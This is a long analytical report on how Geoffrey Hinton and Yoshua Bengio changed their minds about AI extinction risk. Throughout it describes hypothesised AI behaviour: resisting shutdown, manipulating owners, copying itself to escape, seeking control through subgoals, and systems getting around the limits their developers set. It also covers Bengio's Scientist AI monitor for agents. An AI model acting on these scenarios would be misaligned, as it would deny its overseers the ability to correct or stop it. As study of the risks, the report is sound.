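Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving. That same month, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." The New York Times announced his departure on 1 May. A few days later, Fortune (2023) quoted him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. His unease had been building for about a year, though the last step does seem to have been sudden.

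Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". But he told Lazarus it might now be 20 years, or maybe five, and on Twitter that week he predicted five to 20 years, without much confidence. He remembered his earlier view roughly accurately, though he may have made it sound a little closer to his new one than it was. The date he gave Bostrom in 2015 was at least 55 years off, and according to Rothman he had long thought neural networks might bear fruit a century later, after he was dead.

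Some reports said Hinton resigned from Google specifically to warn people, but the reasons he gave Lazarus were more mixed. He was 75 and found it harder to keep track of technical details. He wanted to say good things about Google and would be more credible from outside. And although Google didn't tell him what to say, he was aware of censoring himself. He did praise Google after all. He thought it had held back its chatbots for as long as it was in the lead, and had lost that choice when Microsoft put money into OpenAI. At the end of the month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

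He also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before". That fairly describes the 2018 interview, and it makes his change a reversal as this report uses the term, although he had never argued that superintelligence would be easy to control.

### Why digital copies might learn better than brains

Hinton's technical argument starts from the fact that a neural network keeps its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The network learns by changing these weights. The slow way, as Hinton explained to Ford, is to change one weight slightly, keep the change if the network does better, and go on to the next weight. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works backwards from the error and computes for every weight at once whether it should be slightly larger or smaller. In a network with a billion weights, that is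 about a billion times faster.

A digital network can exist in many exact copies, which can share what they learn. For example, two copies might start with a certain weight at 0.50 and study different data. From its data, the first copy calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the second calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The computers average the two changes and set the weight to 0.51 in both copies, then do the same for every other weight. Each copy has now learned from data that only the other saw, and because the copies are still identical, they can repeat the process with new data. The method also works with more than two copies. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, Hinton imagined 10,000 of them. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

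Brains can't do this. Each person's neurons are wired differently, so a list of the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, where the same connections may not exist. People have to pass on knowledge indirectly, by saying and doing things that others can learn to imitate. At a conference in May 2023, Hinton illustrated how badly this works by saying that if he knew a lot about quantum mechanics and wanted someone else to know it, he would face "a long, painful process". Brown reports the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

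Networks with different weights can also teach one another in this indirect way, and Hinton had devised a method for it, called distillation, to transfer knowledge from a large network to one small enough for a phone. The small network learns from the probability the large one gives to every possible answer, not just from the right answer. In the profile that Scanlan annotated for a journalism site, Hinton compares this to an art teacher who tells the class that a painting is a Titian, but a peculiar one, because parts of it are quite like a Raphael. The class learns more from that than from the name alone. The small network still needs a great many examples, while an exact copy only has to apply the changes.

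Two further observations made the case look stronger to him. First, he told Scott Pelley of CBS, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, that even the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He took this as a sign that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Second, digital knowledge can outlast its hardware. He told the conference that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us," because if a computer breaks, its owner can load the stored weights into another one.

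All this takes a lot of energy. A brain runs on about 30 watts. Hinton thinks that evolution could never have produced a digital intelligence, because no animal could supply enough energy to run one, and that people had to build it.

### The same comparison in numbers

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey information at about the same rate, roughly 39 bits a second. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) If a network has a trillion weights and each change to a weight takes 16 bits to write down, one full update is 16 trillion bits. Someone reading it out at 39 bits a second would need 410 billion seconds, or about 13,000 years without a pause. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second, about ten billion times the rate of speech, would need 40 seconds.

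That factor is correct but rather misleading. The computer calculates the update from the weights that every copy already has and the data that one copy has just studied, so the update can't contain more new information than the data did. If the copy studied a million words, a person could have read them aloud in about 111 hours, at 150 words a minute. That's still 10,000 times as long as 40 seconds, but far less than ten billion times as long.

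Most of the advantage comes from the number of copies. If 10,000 copies each study a different million words and then pool their changes, every copy has learned from ten billion words. A person would have to listen day and night for about 127 years to hear that many, and would remember only some of what they heard. Better teaching can't get a single brain past this limit, because a human life is too short.

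### Hinton already had the premises in 2018

Both halves of this argument are in Ford's book. Hinton told Ford that nobody could give him their connection strengths, and that they would be no use to him anyway. A page or two later, he said that very advanced intelligence would need communities of systems, because a community can see much more data than one system. He added that the systems would have to communicate what they learned.

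When Ford asked whether he meant something emerging from the internet, Hinton said no, "it's the same with people", who know most of what they know because others worked it out and passed it on. He expected artificial intelligence to be like that too. He had just explained why people can't share weights, but he didn't connect this to his comparison, which doesn't hold if machines can. Engineers were already training single networks on many machines at once, so he had the facts to make the connection.

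In 2018 he had no reason to think the advantage would matter. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better and that the machines were "kind of wimpy attempts" to copy them. As long as that looked true, the ease of copying models was just a convenience for engineers. He saw it differently after PaLM explained a joke. I think PaLM and the argument about copies changed his mind together. The argument had not been enough by itself, since it had been available for at least five years, but it gave him a reason to expect machines to surpass people and not just match them.

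### Objections to the argument

Brains seem to learn from far fewer examples than language models do. A person who heard 150 words a minute in every waking minute until age 20 would have heard about a billion words, while language models train on trillions. If the models need thousands of times as much text to reach a similar command of language, they look like worse learners.

Hinton answered this at the MIT panel. He said people had been unfairly comparing what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network can learn from a little data, when the undergraduate already knows a great deal. If the undergraduate and a large language model are given a few examples of the same unfamiliar task, the gap is much smaller. That's a good answer about new tasks, but it doesn't explain why the model needed so much text to gain its existing knowledge, although evolution also did some of the undergraduate's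 preparation. This may hardly matter for the question of danger, since needing more text to train doesn't make a machine less capable afterwards.

Hinton's point about a trillion connections is weaker than he made it sound. A long life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has some 40,000 for every second of experience. It has connections to spare but has to learn as much as possible from very little experience. A model with a trillion weights that trains on ten trillion words has one weight for every ten words, so it has to store knowledge compactly. The brain might be good at learning from little experience, and the model at storing a lot in few connections. Much of a brain's wiring also serves sight, balance and movement, which a chatbot doesn't need.

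Pooling knowledge also may not broaden ability. Someone who knew what 10,000 students know would be very well informed, but wouldn't obviously be able to make discoveries. Pietro Perona of Caltech, who sat on the same panel, granted that machines can share what they have learned "through just batches of parameters", but he thought they relied on correlations. In his view, finding out what causes what requires intervening in the world and observing what happens, and no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the result.

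Hinton usually replies with the example of a doctor. He told Lazarus that someone with a rare condition is lucky to find a doctor who has seen one case before, whereas an AI doctor could have seen 100 million patients, dozens of them with that condition. Such a doctor would notice patterns that no ordinary doctor could, which is surely an ability and not just a larger store of facts. But this ability depends on patterns that are already in the records, and Perona was asking about knowledge that isn't in any record until someone runs the experiment.

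Three years later, Perona's example of what machines supposedly couldn't do, designing and running experiments, looks less secure. In Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of an interview from that October, Hinton describes giving GPT a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm. Within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and returned results, work that would have taken him about a week. He still had to choose the question and judge what the results meant. This was also an experiment on a computer, where trying things is easy, and the same may not hold at a biologist's bench.

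Other sceptics say that a language model only processes text about a world it has never lived in. Hinton thinks that to be really good at guessing the next word, a system has to understand what the text is about. He told Rothman that the bits in his body came from animals he had eaten, but that it would be very misleading to describe him that way. On the MIT panel, Hassabis agreed with much of what Hinton had said. He recalled that five years earlier, researchers would have argued about how such systems could ever form abstract concepts, perhaps by acting in the real world or in simulations, and "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it". He compared the text of the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground when people needed them for the Industrial Revolution.

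### From better intelligence to danger

A better form of intelligence would not necessarily harm anyone, so Hinton needs a further argument for the danger. He uses instrumental convergence, put in everyday words. He argues that a system that sets itself subgoals, as a traveller sets the subgoal of reaching an airport, will find that getting more control helps with nearly everything. He likes to illustrate this with a baby in a highchair who learns how to control its mother by dropping a spoon, watching her pick it up, and dropping it again.

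Bostrom allowed for exceptions, but Hinton told Rothman, in their conversation broadcast by WNYC Studios, that an AI will "certainly" work it out, and very quickly. He offered no extra evidence for this certainty. He made a more defensible claim when he said that nobody knows how to give a system goals that make it do useful work and never want to take over.

Hinton gave Lazarus a second argument, which works even if no system reasons that it should seek power. If several advanced AIs exist and one makes more copies of itself than the rest, it will end up replacing them, as a more infectious strain of a virus does. Being nice to people may not help an AI copy itself. The argument depends on the systems being free to copy themselves, which their owners would have some interest in preventing.

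Hinton expects that a much more intelligent system would talk its owners out of shutting it down. It would have read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote, and he notes that a person who is good at manipulating others can get a crowd to invade a building in Washington without going there.

### How likely he thinks extinction is

Hinton dislikes giving a number, and the numbers he has given mean different things. When Lazarus pushed him in May 2023, he said that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about the situation should say 50%. He credited Pascal with the rule and called his own summary very sloppy. His 50% therefore meant that he didn't know. The rule's answer also depends on how one counts the alternatives. If they are that AI kills everyone, some people or nobody, the rule puts the chance of extinction at a third.

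In June 2024 he said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he quoted 10 to 20% because other people whose opinion he respected thought it was lower. That December he told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%, and he repeated the figure in August 2025. The public figure is therefore an average that includes the views of people who disagree with him. That is a sensible way to form an estimate, but it makes the figure an odd one to quote as a personal warning from a "godfather of AI". Even 10% is a million times the one in 10 million that Ng gave the Senate forum. Both men know the technology too well for a disagreement over a technical detail to explain a gap that large.

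When Channel 4 News asked Hinton in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, he again answered in words rather than with a probability, saying there was "a significant chance of that", according to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He had told Lazarus the same thing, in almost the same words, three and a half years earlier. His alarm has stayed steady since 2023, while AI systems have improved enormously.

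### The mother and the baby

Hinton has since turned his 2015 comparison to a mother and baby into a proposal. At first he used it as an exception that showed how little hope there was of controlling something more intelligent. In 2023 he told Lazarus that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he gave two reasons why it wouldn't apply to AI. Evolution has made mothers unable to stand their babies' crying, and the difference in intelligence between mother and baby is small compared with the one he expects between AI and people.

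He was already hoping for something similar, though. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, from the same year, he said that people might be able to keep the machines caring much more about people than about themselves, "but maybe not". In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he argued that developers should stop trying to keep AI submissive, because a much smarter system would get round any restraint. He proposed giving it something like maternal instincts instead, so that it would still care for people once it was more powerful than they were. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who built the image collection on which Hinton's students had their breakthrough in 2012, said at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the matter.

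This is an attempt to shape the system's goals, so it faces the problem Bostrom saw in 2014, that nobody knew how to do that. It also gives up the ability to correct the system, which is half of what control usually means. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it can't correct her if she is wrong about what is good for it. Hinton seems to accept this, and would like the system to care about people if they can't stay in charge.

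The comparison itself is open to doubt. Maternal care evolved over millions of generations because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Training puts no such pressure on a language model, and by Hinton's own argument about copies, competition among AIs might select against care.

### What he was asking for in 2026

In 2023 Hinton was warning about AI but had no plan for making it safe. He told Rothman that everyone knows what a solution to climate change looks like and only the will is missing, but on AI, "I have no advice". He told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause in AI development, because China wouldn't join one. He suggested that young researchers compare how many people were making AI better with how many were working on keeping it under control, and go where they could make the most difference.

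His warnings had become much more specific by 16 September 2026, when he addressed a briefing on AI for US senators at the Capitol. He came away slightly more optimistic, according to Huxiu, but pointed out that the senators who attend such meetings are the ones who already care. He now wants developers to prove that a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must do for a new medicine, with someone independent checking the evidence. At present companies tend to release a model and fix problems afterwards. He thought that governments might have only one or two years to prepare, because models were improving so fast and had begun to help build their successors. He also said that AI wouldn't stop, because it was too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to refuse to use it.

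Hinton's reason is the same one he gave in 2023. Even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", he said in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He now adds that the problem is no longer theoretical, because he has seen systems get around the limits their developers set and find another way to the goal.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's predictions that autumn. Hinton replied that people were creating "alien beings", and he joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Critics can point to mistakes in his earlier forecasts. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, but the world still employs plenty of radiologists.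 He also expected progress in language to take much longer than it did. His estimate of five to 20 years therefore needs wide margins in both directions.

When Kennedy spoke to Hinton in the week that Anthropic sold its shares to the public, Hinton favoured slowing down. He was glad that the company at least warned about its own technology, but he wasn't convinced by its argument that it should continue in case China got there first. He thought that AI was close to being able to develop its next version without human help. This step leads to Good's intelligence explosion, and Hinton had not mentioned it to Ford in 2018.

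### Books, colleagues and regret

Hinton explained his change of mind to Lazarus and the MIT panel by talking about PaLM, analog hardware and fifty years of being wrong about the brain. He mentioned no book in either account. When he met Bostrom eight years earlier, he already believed that control would be hard, so there was less for *Superintelligence* to change than people tend to assume. He doesn't claim the arguments as his own, either. He called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and said that others had talked about them much more than he had.

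Hinton mentioned only one colleague to Lazarus: Ilya Sutskever, his former student, who was then chief scientist at OpenAI. He said they talked regularly and that Sutskever was "quite concerned" but didn't think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research. Sutskever may well have had some influence on Hinton, though Hinton doesn't say so.

He has been less consistent about regret. The New York Times reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it otherwise. In the same week he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." He said working on AI had been a wise decision at the time, because the benefits looked great and certain while the risks looked uncertain and distant. That defence depends entirely on his old timeline. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his views in 2015,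 when he already doubted that people could control a superintelligent machine, expected governments to terrorise people with it, and gave the sweetness of discovery as his real reason for continuing.

On 3 November 2026, Hinton said that people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, and that it could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). The forecast was new, but he had told Rothman in 2023 that it wasn't unreasonable to think people would be better off without AI, as they might have been without fossil fuels. He had also told Rothman that nobody was going to stop AI.

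## Yoshua Bengio, who read a book on the risk in 2019 and changed course in 2023

Yoshua Bengio's reversal is the best documented, partly because he wrote a long account of it in August 2023. It is also the most direct test of whether a book changed anyone's mind. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication, understood its argument and went on with his research as before. By the spring of 2023 he was signing letters about the danger. People tend to simplify the story when they describe their own change of mind, but Bengio had been answering questions on the subject since 2015, and his account can be compared with those answers.

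### "Science fiction"

In 2018 Martin Ford asked Bengio about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, and about an AI that improves itself in a loop. Bengio said he was not concerned. In the interview as Packt Publishing printed it, he called such scenarios unrealistic, incompatible with how people were building AI, and "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought the fears might be drawing attention away from killer robots and from biased data that reinforces discrimination, which governments could act on at once. But he thought it was fine for some people to study the question, and he allowed that things might be different in a few decades, though he said he had "no idea".

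Bengio had explained the objection more fully two years earlier in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, when Knight (2016) asked him about self-improving AI. He replied that machine learning is a slow, painstaking process of acquiring information from millions of examples. A machine does improve itself this way, he said, but very slowly and only at specialised tasks. The algorithms in his laboratory were "not at all like little virus things that are self-programming". He agreed that people should be talking about the long-term consequences of AI, but he worried more about misuse, such as bad military uses and advertising clever enough to manipulate people.

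This was an accurate description of AI in 2016, but a weak reason not to worry about later machines, since people could go on to build AI differently. A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed this at the time, in a thread titled *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. The reader wrote that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with the idea that extinction was imminent, but that the interview didn't cover extinction at a later date, which still seemed important.

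Bengio also had reason to distrust his own sense of how fast the field moved. He told Ford that nobody had really expected the breakthroughs in speech recognition, vision, translation and the game of Go. In 2014 his own group's results in captioning images amazed him, and a year earlier he would have said they weren't possible so soon. In the interview, he didn't apply this lesson to human-level AI.

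On a podcast in October 2017, Bengio was asked whether people would ever build AI as versatile as a human, and he answered "Certainly" (Voices in AI, 2017). He said that nobody should be asking when, and compared researchers to climbers on a mountain that blocks their view of what is behind it. If this was the last mountain, incremental work and enough computing power might get them to human-level AI in maybe ten years, but if there was another one behind it, they could be stuck for a hundred.

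### A student, a conference and a grant

By the time he spoke to Ford, Bengio had been hearing the argument about superintelligence for about five years. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very worried about superintelligence. Bengio has since said that he "didn't really pay too much attention", because he thought human-level AI was far away and its benefits would come first.

In 2014 Bengio was "pretty dismissive of the whole issue", according to someone who talked to him at a conference and described it three years later in another LessWrong thread, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter the next January. But in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, he said that what people in his field did worry about was fear-mongering, which confused the public and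 might put off investors and students. He also said there were "crazy people out there" who believed the claims of extreme danger and might target researchers.

In the 2016 thread, Krueger wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved". In January 2017 Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar. Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, recorded that the discussions of safe AI "left a strong impression" on him. He singled out a talk by Russell, whose proposals he found well thought out and inspiring. He also confirmed to Conn that he had been thinking less about AI safety before the conference.

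He signed the principles that came out of the meeting, but had a reservation about one that called for highly autonomous systems whose goals "can be assured to align with human values". Bengio thought "assured" was too strong and would have preferred a promise to do one's best. He said much of what people value is innate, so a machine may not be able to learn it from data, and philosophers may not be able to find it by introspection.

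That July, Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder concerned with global catastrophes, awarded his group $1.6 million over four years for research on AI safety. The grant covered the full $400,000 a year that Bengio said he could use productively. The funder's technical advisers had reservations about parts of his research plan, but its staff found "significant overlap" between his perspective on safety and their own.

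Bengio was a year into a grant for work on the risks of advanced AI when he told Ford that the scenarios were science fiction. He may have been blunter with Ford, who had brought up Musk, than he was with a funder. He could also take the grant and dismiss the scenarios without contradiction, because making ordinary machines do what people mean is a real problem, and one can work on it while thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy. By then he had heard the case for the risk from a student he knew well, from Russell in person and from people who were paying him to study it, but he still did not treat the danger as a present concern.

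### What the book did

Bengio recounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that reading and evaluating a preprint of *Human Compatible* made him more aware of a possible existential risk if people failed to keep control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was on balance good for science and society, with a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would become relevant only in a distant future.

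He gives four reasons for having thought so. He believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in the laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain many benefits long before the danger arrived. He also thought AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. Andrew Ng's argument was similar, except that he also made a comparison to Mars.

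Most of this matches what he said at the time. His endorsement of Russell's *Human Compatible* confirms that he took the book seriously. He wrote that it addressed "a fundamental challenge for humanity", namely machines that do what people ask but not what they intend, and he called it "essential reading if you care about our future". Book endorsements tend to be generous, and his mentioned neither extinction nor a date, but it was very different from his description of the danger as "science fiction" a year or so before. He also joined an online debate about the danger with Russell and LeCun that autumn.

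By his account, the book changed his view of whether superintelligence, if built, would be hard to control. He described the change to the journalist Garrison Lovely in an autumn 2023 interview, which Obsolete published as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have answered the worry about machines smarter than people with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". After reading Russell's book, he began to realize that the problem was not so easy.

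His reservation about the word "assured" suggests that he already had some doubts in January 2017, just after he heard Russell speak. So Russell seems to have begun influencing him two years before the book, which probably strengthened his doubts. In his written account, Bengio doesn't mention the conference or the grant, and he names Krueger only in the acknowledgments at the end, so anyone who reads only that account will give the book too much credit for introducing him to the problem.

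Bengio recalls believing that human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, but in 2017 he refused to give a date and allowed that it might take as little as ten years.

### ChatGPT and the reasoning gap

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures. He found odd cases where it gave incoherent answers, which reassured him that it was still far from what he calls "System 2" abilities.

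The term comes from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman made it famous. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone sees at a glance that a face is angry. System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when someone works out which of two loans will cost less. By the 2010s neural networks were very good at System 1 tasks but poor at System 2 tasks. Bengio had spent almost a decade trying to fix this. He traces the effort back to his group's work on attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input at each step. Engineers later built large language models around it.

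Within a month or two his opinion of ChatGPT had changed. It still made things up and contradicted itself, but it had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. The 2017 podcast shows why he was surprised. The host complained that he had yet to find a chatbot that could say whether a nickel or the sun was bigger. Bengio answered that nobody knew how to give computers common sense, because people pick it up as children and hardly ever write it down. At most, he said, some of it might be implicit in books, and that turned out to be enough for a network trained on a large part of everything people have written.

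GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in deliberate, or "System 2", reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Yet he and others had published papers arguing that such systems lacked particular ingredients for System 2. If the same design could reason better through scale alone, perhaps it lacked less than they had thought.

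Bengio had another reason to shorten his timeline. For more than two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the rest of the gap. People outside the field could take comfort in AI's inability to reason properly, but that was harder for Bengio because his job was to make it reason and he thought he might succeed.

By August 2023, Bengio was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043. Hinton had given the same range in May, without much confidence.

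Ninety per cent is a high probability to put on a fifteen-year range, especially for Bengio, who had said in 2017 that numerical forecasts were not very informative. His reason was that researchers, like climbers, can't see the next mountain. GPT-4 was good evidence that the known obstacles were smaller than they had looked, but it didn't rule out others. A wider range would have been easier to defend and would have led to much the same conclusion, because a one-in-four chance of human-level AI within twenty years is reason enough to work on controlling it.

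He has turned out to be right about the gap he was watching. Developers now train models to write a private chain of thought before they answer, and reward them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. They did this by building on the language models that had surprised him.

Bengio described the combined effect to Lovely as "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell that nobody knew how to make superhuman AI safe, and he learned from GPT that it might come in five years. If he is right, neither would have been enough alone. There is good evidence that the book wasn't enough, because he knew its argument for more than three years without changing course. It is harder to say how ChatGPT would have affected someone who had never heard the argument. Ng and LeCun knew the argument and saw the same models, but they weren't persuaded.

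### The pause letter

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Bengio's signature was the first public sign that he had changed course.

The first reason he gives for signing is the risk of misuse, which had been his main worry since at least 2016. Language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about society that bad actors might one day use against democracy, public safety and national security. Anyone could turn a harmless-looking model to these purposes with the right prompt or a little extra training, at almost no cost and without much skill. People were also turning chatbots into agents, such as AutoGPT, that pursued goals on the internet, which raised the possibility of losing control of them.

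By his account, he began to read more about AI safety only then, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had started from a danger he already took seriously, found that it had become much more urgent, and then returned to the literature on control believing that less time was left. Russell's book therefore did not lead him directly to fear of extinction. That May he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

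Hinton can't have started this, because he announced his departure from Google on 1 May, after Bengio had signed the letter, but he may well have reinforced it. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge that month for the argument that digital machines can share knowledge far faster than people, so any machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon exceed it.

### How a dangerous AI might arise

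Bengio wrote blog posts in 2023 on how "rogue" AIs could come about, and he discussed the same subject with Lovely. He assumes that intelligence, much like physics, rests on a few simple principles, and that machines can use them. Once machines do so as well as people, he argues, the advantages of digital hardware will make them more intelligent than people. If such a machine is an agent with its own goals, it will be something like a new species, able to overpower people if it wants to.

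Bengio sees two ways an AI could get goals that conflict with human interests. One is by accident. Nobody knows how to specify precisely enough what people want, so a system may learn to pursue something slightly different, and almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he gave the example of an AI that understands its developers will want to shut it down to replace it with a better version. It may try to escape, and if it is good enough at hacking to copy itself onto many computers, he said, "We could not just pull the plug."

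The other way is that someone builds an unsafe AI on purpose. Even if researchers discover how to build a safe one, someone else could use the same methods to do this. Criminals and hostile governments might, and so might the small minority of people who would like machines to have interests and a history of their own. Lovely mentioned that Google co-founder Larry Page had reportedly called objections to this "speciesist", and Bengio said that the AI researcher Richard Sutton had made the same arguments. "It gives me the creeps," Bengio said. He would make it a crime to work towards such machines, as many countries have done with human cloning.

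This is Bengio's most useful addition to the argument, because it doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Someone who thinks intelligence brings no wish to dominate can still accept that a person might build one in. It also means a technical solution would not be enough, because safe systems may be slower and more expensive, so people will be tempted to do without them. Bengio compares this with medicine, where he says safety accounts for about 97% of what a company spends on designing a drug, and companies pay because the law requires it.

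Critics usually object that all this is speculative, an objection Bengio told Lovely he found dishonest. There are no statistics on human extinction, because it hasn't happened, and nobody can simulate the next decade of research and politics the way climate scientists simulate the atmosphere, so people have to think through scenarios. He doesn't know whether losing control would mean extinction, but he regards regulation as a fairly cheap insurance policy.

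"Dishonest" is unfair, since Bengio himself had called these scenarios science fiction five years earlier, presumably in good faith. The comparison with insurance is better, but it needs support, because one could use it to defend precautions against almost anything, including Ng's hostile aliens. AI is different from the aliens because several companies have announced that they intend to build human-level AI or something beyond it, and they are spending billions of dollars on the effort. That makes the probability high enough to matter, though it doesn't establish what the probability is. Ng would also deny that the precautions would be a small burden, since he thinks licences and similar rules would crush smaller developers.

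In his August 2023 account, Bengio also tells a story, taken from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down. Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions, a view he could hold even if he accepted Fermi's number. A scientist should wait for good evidence before publishing a claim, but someone deciding what to do about a one-in-ten chance of disaster can't always wait. Bengio's caution resembled Fermi's when he answered Ford in 2018, but since 2023 he has favored precautions, as Szilard did.

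He argued this case against LeCun at the Munk Debate in Toronto that June. In October 2023 he warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in a position paper with Hinton, Kahneman and others, on which he and Hinton were listed first. The next month he took on producing an international report on the science of advanced AI and its risks, modelled loosely on the reports that climate scientists write for governments.

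### Why he thinks he looked away

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He did say that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea of doing something useful.

Bengio has returned to this point many times. He writes that accepting the argument requires researchers to question the value of their own work, and that most people want to see themselves as good. Because it is painful to think they may have helped build something very destructive, people brush the thought aside or settle for reassuring arguments. He includes himself, describing his younger self as "somehow looking the other way". In January 2026 he called this motivated cognition and told Goldman that people keep a thought from forming at all when it threatens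 their self-image.

Bengio's statements in 2017 give some support to his own explanation for his years of inaction, though a simpler one is that he thought human-level AI was far off and so had nothing to look away from. He was certain that human-level AI was possible, allowed that it might take only ten years, and doubted that anyone could guarantee its values. Together, these beliefs gave him some cause for alarm, but he held all three within a single year and then told Ford he wasn't concerned. Something kept him from connecting them, and discomfort is a reasonable guess, although he may just have been busy with other things.

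This account is less helpful as an explanation of why other researchers disagree. The same charge can be made against people who warn of the risk, since a scientist famous for warnings would find it painful to discover that the warnings were mistaken. Bengio concedes that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. He also writes that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind, but he doesn't mention that he had used the phrase himself.

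The feeling he describes most often is concern for his family. In August 2023 his grandchild was 20 months old and "very present" in his thoughts. He gave this concern more weight in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said he had read several books and talked to people about the arguments, but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said "love, not fear" made him change direction.

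In 2023, by contrast, he had put the language models and the new timeline first. The two versions are compatible, because the thought that his grandchild might not grow up could only trouble him once he believed the danger might arrive within the child's lifetime. But the earlier version is more detailed and he wrote it closer to the events, so it is the better guide to what changed his beliefs. The later version may explain why he acted on those beliefs instead of agreeing "intellectually" for another four years.

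He has become harder on himself over time. In June 2026 he said that he should have seen earlier "that we were building something that could become extremely powerful", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *We're Building Systems That We Don't Know How to Control* (2026). His self-criticism seems fair given what he was saying in 2017.

### LawZero and an AI without goals

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. Most companies are developing agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights, writing code and negotiating with other software. A Scientist AI would only try to understand the world. Goldman explains that its developers would train it to give honest predictions, with probabilities attached, and would not reward it for pleasing people or completing tasks. Bengio argues that a system without goals has no reason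 to deceive people or resist being switched off.

The Scientist AI could help with scientific research and also watch over agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. The system judging the action would then have no stake in the result.

Bengio had separated understanding from wanting before he became alarmed about AI. On the 2017 podcast he described a very intelligent search engine with no body, and a smart encyclopedia that could answer any question but had no sense of self. He thought a robot would be different because it would have to know how to avoid damage. He was explaining what intelligence is, not how to make it safe.

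Bostrom had earlier warned that agent-like processes might arise inside machines that only answer questions, and his concern applies to Scientist AI too. Bengio's answer is to train it in a way that never encourages such processes to form. Critics doubt that this would work in practice. They also think that the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio accepts that nothing would prevent someone from attaching goals to it. He worries about the technology becoming "a tool of domination", which is one reason he gave LawZero a board of people from outside AI, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

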